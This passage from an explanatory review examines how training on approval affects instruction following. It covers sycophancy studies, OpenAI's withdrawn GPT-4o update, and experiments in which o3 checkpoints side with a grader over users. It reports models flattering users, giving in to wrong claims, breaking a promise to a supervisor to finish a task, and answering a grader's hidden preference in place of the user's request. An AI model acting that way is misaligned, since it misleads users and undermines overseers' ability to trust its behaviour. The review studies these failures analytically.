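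Length explains some of this. Replies grew longer as RLOO training went on but stayed about the same length under CFPO, and longer replies will break more word limits. But RLOO also damaged skills unrelated to pleasing people. Accuracy on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, fell from 72% to 54%, and accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 53% to 38%. Both drops were smaller under CFPO. Large, poorly controlled updates can explain why a model gets worse at pronouns, which a conflict between appeal and the request cannot.

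The size of the change therefore probably caused much of the lost fidelity in this experiment, with appeal causing some of it through longer replies. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed, because the team measured the size of each update but not how far the finished models had moved from the original, and did not train a model with RLOO on random rewards. CFPO also still lost four points, which this reward may cause even under gentle training. For a developer, a fall in instruction following can be a reason to change the algorithm before changing the reward.

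### When flattery breaks a request

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. It only partly overlaps with low fidelity, as these invented examples show.

| Request | Flattering reply | Does it do what the user asked? |
|---|---|---|
| "What are the weak points of my poem?" | Praises the poem and names none | No |
| "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it?" | Agrees | No, because the user wanted a correct answer |
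| "Write a card praising my sister's poem." | Praises the poem | Yes |
| "I'm quitting my job today. Write my resignation letter." | Calls the decision brave and writes a good letter | Yes |

The last reply may be bad for the user, but it is faithful to the request. By contrast, a two-hundred-word reply to a request for fifty words breaks an instruction without flattering anyone. An evaluator should therefore score sycophancy separately, and count it against fidelity only when the user asked for a fact or an honest opinion.

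*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares GPT-5.4-mini under three standing instructions and with no special instruction. The three instructions were to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to agree even at the expense of accuracy, and to be supportive but still allow gentle criticism. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to agree. In the last case, the model was following its instructions when it gave in to the user.

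About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policy questions or to get comments on an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in every group. The accuracy figures come from factual questions and the ratings from conversations about opinions and emails, so the study doesn't show that people dislike correct answers. An assistant may also annoy people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as arguing with them about plastic bags.

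### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version aimed to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

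The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's earlier, blunter explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

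Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured appeal, using thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them would be expected to pass.

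OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

The episode is suggestive but weak evidence of crowding out. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and did not publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. It also did not report that the updated model followed instructions less well. The episode does show that a large developer could mistake appeal for quality despite extensive testing.

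### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy may come from human raters who reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for that preference in three datasets of human choices, using a language model to judge how much each reply agreed with the user. Crowd workers in the HH-RLHF dataset preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points there, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries.

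Much of the preference for agreeable replies was reasonable, because the user was often right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story about raters, but strong optimization can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. Leaving out ties, the HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of about 0.35. If a reward model assigned that whole difference to agreement, ideal training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply over the other by about 35. Actual training is less extreme, but the effect could still be large.

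A more direct test is to measure models at different stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The table compares each model's results after imitation training and after preference training.

| Share of sycophantic replies | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
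| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The largest later increase came in OLMo 3's final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage. The stage that raised Tülu 3's IFEval score by eight points made the model less likely to give in under pressure but more likely to echo users' opinions.

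This does not fully rule out optimizing for approval as a cause. Developers often take the example replies for imitation training from existing assistants, which may already have been optimized for approval. A model trained on those replies could then learn to please by imitating them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces two behaviours to different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already lean towards an answer suggested in the question, and lean further if the source is a professor. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every assistant version gave in more often than the model it came from. In Tülu 3, giving in was most common after imitation training and fell with preference training, in line with Yang and colleagues'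 result. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage, including preference training.

The two studies disagree about the earliest stage, where Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way more often than their later versions. Their test used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with reasons or citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the rebuttal test, points out that the test changes the timing and strength of the pressure together. It also cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a claim substantially alters the result. Sycophancy rates are therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording of the test.

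Sycophancy can also rise without training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model using a judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model became only about 3 points more sycophantic than copies trained with instructions that played those values down, even though the team had picked values likely to cause sycophancy.

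A sycophancy test that penalizes only agreement would reward a model for being contrary. Anthropic tracks what it calls "wet blanket" responses as a separate fault. It reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

### Siding with the grader

A model under strong optimization might learn to work out what its grader will reward and produce that, which is a more general strategy than flattery. On most training tasks, such a model would behave just like one that serves the user, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants.

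Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took a model and made two copies. They trained one on thousands of invented documents according to which graders prefer one coding style and users prefer another, and trained the second on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of programs in a given style, the measure is

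gap = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, graders don't),

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap between grader and users grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gap between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to preferences in general. The growth in the gap between grader and users was clear on short programming tasks and less certain on some others.

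A more serious test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. This time OpenAI's leadership, rather than users, opposed what the grader rewarded. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of about 4.2 in log-odds. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of about 0.7.

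Most of these tests do not involve a user's explicit request. The documents describe what users generally like, and a coding style that nobody asked for is not a requirement. In one transcript that comes closer, the user asks for an odd number, a note in the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

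The grader in these experiments was also an automatic code checker, not a person or a model of what people like, so the results are evidence about optimizing for a score in general. They also come from unfinished, unreleased versions of an OpenAI model. They still matter for measuring fidelity, because a model that follows the grader may obey every instruction when a request looks like a test. Evaluators can reduce that risk by using requests that look like ordinary use, with no visible scoring rules, and by checking whether a hint about grading changes how many requirements the replies meet.
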